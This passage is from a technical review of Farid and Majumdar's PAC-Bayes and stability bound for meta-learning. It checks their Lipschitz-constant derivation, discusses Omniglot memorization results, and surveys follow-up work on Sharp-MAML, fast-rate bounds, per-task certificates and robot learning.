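The Mini-Wiki bounds depend on the Lipschitz constant $c$, which Farid and Majumdar derive incorrectly in the appendix. They define $c$ as a limit on how fast the loss can change as the weights move, so it equals the largest possible length of the gradient. Hardt and colleagues define it the same way. In the appendix, however, Farid and Majumdar derive $c$ from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. That is a different property, called smoothness. For example, a straight line with a slope of 5 has a Lipschitz constant of 5, but its second derivative is zero.

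For $k$ classes, the appendix arrives at $c\le\sqrt{k-1}/k$, or 0.433 for four classes. The true value is easy to check. For a sentence vector of length 1, the gradient's length equals the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right article and 0 for the others. If all weights are zero, every probability is 1/4 and the distance is

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac34\right)^2+3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2}\approx0.866.$$

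So $c$ is at least twice the published value. Because $\beta$ grows with the square of $c$, the stability term should be at least four times as large. The factor cannot exceed 10.7, since the distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds $\sqrt2$. Rescaling the loss divides both versions of $c$ by the same number, so it doesn't change these ratios.

The error does not affect Theorem 3, but the PAC-BUS row of the Mini-Wiki table needs recomputing. An exact correction requires the radius $r$, which Farid and Majumdar do not report. A rough one is possible because the stability term should grow in proportion to $Ta$. The gap between PAC-BUS's bound and its test loss is 0.108 at $Ta = 5$, 0.118 at $Ta = 20$ and 0.121 at $Ta = 25$. If the rest of the gap stayed constant, the published stability terms were about 0.003, 0.013 and 0.017. Multiplying them by four would raise the bounds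 to roughly 0.51, 0.55 and 0.56.

At those values PAC-BUS would still have the lowest bounds in the table. Even with a factor of 10.7, its bounds would probably be lower than those of MR-MAML, which do not involve a Lipschitz constant. But they would be level with FLI-Batch's at three shots and higher at five, so the order of those two methods depends on the recomputation.

### Handwriting with fixed labels

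The third test has no guarantee. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each, to study a failure that Yin and colleagues call memorization. Suppose that each cat in the pet-photo app's training data always carries the same label, 1 or 2. A large network can learn to recognize thousands of individual cats and recall their labels without using the adaptation pictures. Its loss on new pictures of those cats will be low, but it will fail on a new owner's cats because it never learned to learn from examples.

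The usual remedy is to shuffle the labels from task to task, so that only the adaptation examples reveal which label belongs to which class. Yin and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. For example, if each task is a patient and the learner has to suggest medication based on symptoms and medical history, we can't shuffle the drugs at random. Yin and colleagues propose penalizing the information that the initial weights store about the training tasks, reasoning that a network needs to store more to memorize every task than to adapt. Their method, MR-MAML(W), adds to the training loss a KL divergence between the distribution of the weights and a fixed prior. On Omniglot with fixed labels, 20 characters per task and one example of each, it raised accuracy from MAML's 7.8% to 83.3%.

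PAC-BUS(H) is Farid and Majumdar's heuristic for networks of this size. It drops the bounded loss and the ball, and multiplies the PAC-Bayes penalty and $\beta$ by separate weights that the user tunes. It also replaces the fixed worst-case constants in $\beta$ with estimates for the current network, which it updates during training. These changes allow more freedom in training, but the guarantee no longer holds.

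Farid and Majumdar divided 1,200 characters into 20 groups, gave each group a fixed label for training, and tested on the remaining 423 characters. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations. FLI-Online is a version of FLI-Batch that works better in practice.

| | 1 shot | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-BUS(H) | 87.9% ± 0.5 | 95.0% ± 0.9 |
| MR-MAML(W) | 84.2% ± 2.2 | 94.3% ± 0.3 |
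| MAML | 23.4% ± 2.2 | 75.1% ± 4.8 |
| FLI-Online | 22.4% ± 0.5 | 39.1% ± 0.5 |

MAML did better here than in Yin and colleagues' experiments because they divided the characters in a way that causes more severe memorization. The large difference between the top two rows and the bottom two must come mainly from the KL penalty, which both successful methods use. The stability penalty cannot prevent memorization by itself, since a network that ignores its adaptation examples is perfectly stable.

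Farid and Majumdar attribute PAC-BUS(H)'s 3.7-point lead over MR-MAML(W) at one shot to the stability penalty. A learner can easily adapt too strongly to a single example, so this is plausible, but they did not test it by running PAC-BUS(H) without the penalty. They also tuned two penalty weights for their own method and do not describe a separate set of characters for the tuning. At five shots the lead is 0.7 points, within the variation between runs.

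The actual bound is vacuous on Omniglot. Farid and Majumdar attribute this partly to the number of weights in a deep convolutional network, because every weight that moves adds to the divergence. If the posterior shifts each mean by half of the prior's standard deviation and leaves the variances unchanged, each weight adds 1/8. The 200 weights of the Mini-Wiki classifier would add 25, but 100,000 weights would add 12,500, and with 1,000 tasks the PAC-Bayes term alone would be about 2.5. To reduce the stability term as well, Farid and Majumdar suggest regularizing the weights or limiting the size of the gradients, which should give networks with smaller Lipschitz constants. They had no theory of how quickly PAC-BUS converges, so they determined by experiment how many samples a tight bound needs.

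## How other researchers and Majumdar's lab used the paper

Within a year of the paper's publication, Abbas, Xiao and colleagues (2022) restated Theorem 3 as a lemma in *Sharp-MAML* and used it to prove a theorem of their own. They wanted to explain why a change to MAML's training made it more accurate on new tasks.

### A theorem about flat minima

Abbas and colleagues add sharpness-aware minimization, a method by Pierre Foret and colleagues, to the base learner's steps, the meta-learner's steps, or both. Two settings of the weights can have the same training loss, but a small shift can raise the loss steeply at one and hardly at all at the other. Because earlier researchers had found that flatter settings tend to do better on new data, the method minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\alpha$ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Abbas and colleagues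 tested all three versions on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with five classes per task.

| | 1 shot | 5 shots | Training time (1 shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 47.1% | 62.2% | 1 |
| Sharp-MAML, base learner only | 49.7% | 63.2% | 2.6 |
| Sharp-MAML, meta-learner only | 49.6% | 63.1% | 3.6 |
| Sharp-MAML, both | 50.3% | 65.0% | 4.6 |

The gains over MAML are consistent but modest. For Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML, the same comparison lists 50.0% and 66.0%.

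The theorem covers the version that changes only the meta-learner. For a network with $k$ weights, $l$ tasks and $m$ examples per task, and apart from a small constant, it reads

$$F(\hat\theta)\le\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\alpha}\hat F(\hat\theta+\epsilon)+\beta+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2}{\alpha^2}\bigl(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(lm)}{k}}\bigr)^2\Bigr)+2\ln\frac1\delta+5\ln(lm)}{4lm}}.$$

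Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained initial weights, $\hat F$ is the loss after adaptation on the training tasks, and $F$ is the expected loss on new tasks. Abbas and colleagues derive the inequality by centring a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights and a Gaussian prior on zero. Most draws from the posterior lie within $\alpha$ of its centre, so the worst loss in that ball can replace the average over the draws.

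The resulting guarantee covers one specific set of initial weights, whereas Theorem 3 covers only weights drawn at random. To get it, Abbas and colleagues have to assume that random changes to the trained weights do not lower the expected loss on average, which is plausible near a minimum.

They also use the theorem to argue that Sharp-MAML has a smaller bound than ordinary MAML, which they treat as the case where the radius $\alpha$ is close to zero. The logarithm grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks, so some larger radius always gives a smaller bound. But $\alpha$ describes the posterior that the analyst puts around the weights, and the analyst could put the same posterior around MAML's weights. The better argument for Sharp-MAML is that it trains directly on the first term of the bound.

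A more serious problem is that Abbas and colleagues, in the lemma, divide the PAC-Bayes penalty by the total number of examples across all tasks. Farid and Majumdar divide it by the number of tasks, because the tasks are the independent draws. For 1,000 households with ten pictures each and a divergence of 50, dividing by examples instead of tasks lowers the penalty from 0.171 to 0.055, as if the developer had 10,000 households.

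An extreme case shows that the restated lemma cannot hold in general. Suppose half of all households take pictures so clear that every classifier has a loss of 0, and the other half take pictures so dark that every classifier has a loss of 1. The expected loss for a new household is then 0.5. A developer with a million pictures from a single household will measure a loss of 0 half the time, and the lemma will then guarantee a loss close to 0 for everyone. The stability term does not correct this, because the loss doesn't depend on the adaptation pictures, so $\beta$ is zero.

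Dividing by the number of tasks corrects the theorem but makes the penalty much larger. The network in the Mini-ImageNet tests has about 112,000 weights in its convolutional layers alone. With that many weights, a trained weight vector of length 10, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the largest radius that Abbas and colleagues tried, the penalty would fall below 1 only with about 300,000 tasks. Abbas and colleagues give no numerical value for the bound and use it only to explain their results. They could also have left out $\beta$, because their meta-learner trains on validation data.

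### From starting points to learning algorithms

Anastasia Pentina and Christoph Lampert started the PAC-Bayes line of work on meta-learning in 2014. In *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024) review the papers in this line and credit Farid and Majumdar with studying the connection between PAC-Bayes and uniform stability. They criticize the whole group for covering only methods that pass on knowledge through a prior distribution over models. This leaves out methods that train one network to output the weights of another, learn a set of image features that all tasks share, or learn the optimizer itself. To include such methods, they put the prior and posterior over learning algorithms.

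This criticism applies only loosely to Farid and Majumdar's theorem. Each starting point $\theta$, together with the base learner's rule for adapting, is already a learning algorithm, and the first step of their proof works for any deterministic rule with parameters. They also suggest learning a distribution over the base learner's step size. The theorem is narrower in practice because it requires a proved bound on $\beta$ for every algorithm it covers.

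Zakerinia and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a second PAC-Bayes term. With $\pi$ and $\rho$ for the prior and posterior over algorithms, and $R$ and $\hat R$ for the expected loss on future tasks and the measured loss, they prove that

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt l}{\delta}}{2l}}+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\|\pi)+C+\ln\frac{8lm}{\delta}+1}{2lm}}.$$

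The term with $2l$ under the root covers new tasks and is nearly the same as Farid and Majumdar's PAC-Bayes penalty. In the other term, $C$ adds up how far the base learner moves from a shared prior on every training task, plus a penalty for choosing that prior. Dividing $C$ by $lm$ is valid because this term covers only new data from the training tasks.

Using a single inequality for all the training tasks also avoids the union bound that weakened Amit and Meir's result. For 1,000 tasks with ten examples each, $\delta=0.01$ and no divergence from any prior, the within-task penalty is 0.029, compared with about 0.90 for Amit and Meir. But a base learner has to diverge from the shared prior to learn. The penalty rises to 0.23 if that divergence is 1 on every task, and to 0.50 if it is 5.

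Stability can still give the smaller term. In the earlier example of five small steps on ten pictures with a convex loss, $\beta$ is at most 0.1. The new term stays below 0.1 only if the average divergence per task is less than about 0.18, even without counting the penalty for choosing the algorithm or the shared prior. However, the divergence depends on how the base learner used the actual data, while $\beta$ must hold for the worst possible dataset. Zakerinia and colleagues report that their bound is numerically tighter than earlier ones even for methods that work through a prior, and that using it as a training objective improves predictions.

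### Tighter bounds and deeper networks

PAC-BUS gave no useful guarantee for the convolutional network on Omniglot. At the same NeurIPS conference, Qi Chen, Changjian Shui and Mario Marchand presented a bound that was not vacuous for deep few-shot learning. Their bound uses information theory to limit overfitting by how much information the trained model contains about its training data. They applied it to a version of MAML that adds random noise to its steps.

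Zakerinia and colleagues point out that information-theoretic bounds typically hold on average over the draw of training tasks, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability. A developer has only one collection of households, and a bound that holds on average over all possible collections may fail for that one. Zakerinia and colleagues add that information-theoretic bounds are harder to compute.

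A guarantee can also be tighter when the measured loss is low, because small losses fluctuate less. The square root in Theorem 3 adds the same allowance for chance whether the measured loss is 0 or 0.5, but a "fast-rate" bound adds less at low losses. For 1,000 tasks and a divergence of 50, the fast-rate version of the PAC-Bayes theorem adds 0.057 to a measured loss of 0, instead of 0.171. For a measured loss of 0.10, it gives a limit of 0.232 instead of 0.271. Farid and Majumdar could adopt the fast-rate version without changing the rest of their proof, and they note that other PAC-Bayes bounds can replace the one they use.

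*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level*, by Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, gives a theoretical reason to expect fast rates across tasks. In ordinary learning, a fast rate usually depends on Bernstein's condition, which requires the randomness in the loss to shrink as the learner approaches the best possible result. They study learners that update a prior in a way similar to Bayes' rule. They prove that when the prior is learned from earlier tasks, Bernstein's condition always holds at that level, even if it fails within the tasks.

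Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, extend fast rates to tasks with unequal amounts of data. They mention Farid and Majumdar in a list of ten papers that followed Pentina and Lampert's. Farid and Majumdar's Theorem 3 takes the same number of adaptation examples from every task, but households may have ten pictures or a thousand. If half have ten and half have 1,000, the usual fast-rate proof gives a bound that shrinks only as if every household had ten. Older square-root bounds behave as if each had about 20, the harmonic mean. Zakerinia and Lampert weight each task's gap between measured and expected loss by its number of examples, so tasks with few examples no longer limit how much the bound improves from tasks with many.

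When tasks have different amounts of data, there is also more than one way to define the average loss. A developer who wants to satisfy every household should count households equally, while one who wants the fewest mistakes overall should give more weight to households with many pictures. Zakerinia and Lampert prove separate bounds for these two aims, compute them numerically, and find that they are stronger than earlier bounds in some cases.

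### Stability at both levels again

Wang and Arora (2024) returned to Maurer's approach and used stability for the whole learner. *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning* defines uniform meta-stability, which limits how much the loss can change after simultaneously replacing one training task and one of the new task's adaptation examples. Wang and Arora describe two algorithms that satisfy this definition, one based on regularized loss minimization and the other on gradient descent, although Farid and Majumdar had thought stability hard for a meta-learner to achieve. They derive explicit bounds for convex problems with smooth losses and for some non-convex problems.

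In *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning: the Impact of Inner-Levels*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) focus on what the base learner does. For base learners that use gradient descent, they find a trade-off consistent with the conflict between test loss and bound in Farid and Majumdar's experiments. They find no such conflict for proximal descent, in which each update minimizes the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current weights. In that case, they report, more work by the base learner is beneficial.

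### A certificate for each new task

All the bounds so far concern an average over new tasks, but a cat owner would rather know how well the app will work on their own pictures. In *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) provide a separate guarantee for each trained model. In their overview of earlier research, they list stability and PAC-Bayes as separate approaches to meta-learning and do not mention Farid and Majumdar's combination of the two.

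Leblanc and colleagues replace gradient steps with a hypernetwork, a network that reads a task's examples and outputs the weights of a classifier. A narrow bottleneck in the middle of the hypernetwork limits the information passing through it. In one version, the hypernetwork selects a few of the examples and builds the classifier using only those and, sometimes, a short message. The remaining examples serve as test data. Because the hypernetwork selects the examples, the bound has to account for every selection it could have made.

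Suppose a household has 260 pictures, the hypernetwork keeps five without adding a message, and the classifier labels the other 255 correctly. A classifier with a true error rate of $r$ would label all 255 correctly with probability $(1-r)^{255}$. There are about 9.5 billion ways to choose five pictures from 260. After dividing the 1% chance of failure among them, the developer can guarantee an error rate of at most about 10% for this household. With only ten pictures, two kept and eight labelled correctly, the same calculation gives 65%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing between two cats.

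A certificate for one task therefore needs far more data than few-shot learning usually provides, whereas Farid and Majumdar's bound on the average can use data from thousands of other households. But the individual certificate does not require the new household to resemble the old ones. The theorem assumes only that the hypernetwork is fixed in advance and that the household's own pictures are independent draws from one distribution. If the household is unusual, the classifier will probably make more mistakes on the remaining pictures, and the guarantee will be weaker but still valid.

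### Back to robots

The work grew out of robotics, but the 2021 paper has no robot experiment. In it, Farid and Majumdar name reinforcement learning as a potential application and mention robots that interact with people as a case where poor performance "is not an option".

A National Science Foundation award for Majumdar's project on robot control helped fund the paper. Its funding period began in August 2021, six months after the first version of the paper appeared. The award's abstract, as copied on the grants database Grantome, describes plans for policies with guarantees for new environments, robustness to changed conditions and tests on drones, but does not mention meta-learning. In his April 2022 slides on the project, Majumdar apparently places the paper under "Inductive biases for stronger generalization". An inductive bias is a preference that a learner brings to its data, such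 as the starting point that a meta-learner chooses.

The laboratory's next papers with Farid dealt with the assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2022) uses the PAC-Bayes bound to detect when this assumption fails. If a robot does much worse than its guarantee allows, the distribution has probably changed. For example, the drone in the earlier experiments had a guaranteed crash rate of at most 11.4%. At that rate, it would crash on five or more of ten courses only about 0.3% of the time. Five crashes would therefore be strong evidence that the courses had changed, even allowing for the 1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. The method would not detect a change that doesn't affect the robot's performance, such as a new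 wall colour that its policy ignores. The journal version, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts With Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*.

That method needs some failures before it can raise an alarm. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues instead train a second model to predict when a given policy will fail. They use PAC-Bayes theory to bound its false alarms and its missed failures separately, because a predictor can have a low overall error rate and still miss every failure. For example, if a robot fails 5% of the time, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

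These papers continue the PAC-Bayes half of the 2021 theorem, and their abstracts mention neither meta-learning nor stability. The abstract of an October 2022 talk, Majumdar (2022), in *Learning-Based Robot Control from Vision*, doesn't mention them either. It covers guarantees for navigation and grasping and the limits that imperfect sensors impose. Princeton University's *Robot Learning with Formal Guarantees on Out-of-Distribution Detection and Generalization* lists a Navy-funded project of Majumdar's that ran from January 2023 to June 2026, and its title also refers to unfamiliar environments. In *Alec Farid*, a profile on NVIDIA's research site from his time as an intern there, Farid describes an interest in guarantees for robots in new settings and in recognizing when they are unprepared. None of these documents reports using the meta-learning bound on a robot.

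The stability term $\beta$ may be unnecessary for a robot that practises in simulation. One more run of the adapted policy in each training environment can serve as validation data, and the theorem from *PAC-Bayes Control* then applies without $\beta$. The stability argument would also be hard to apply to such a robot, because it compares two datasets that differ in only one example. A robot's practice data depend on its own actions, so changing one early trial can change all the later ones.
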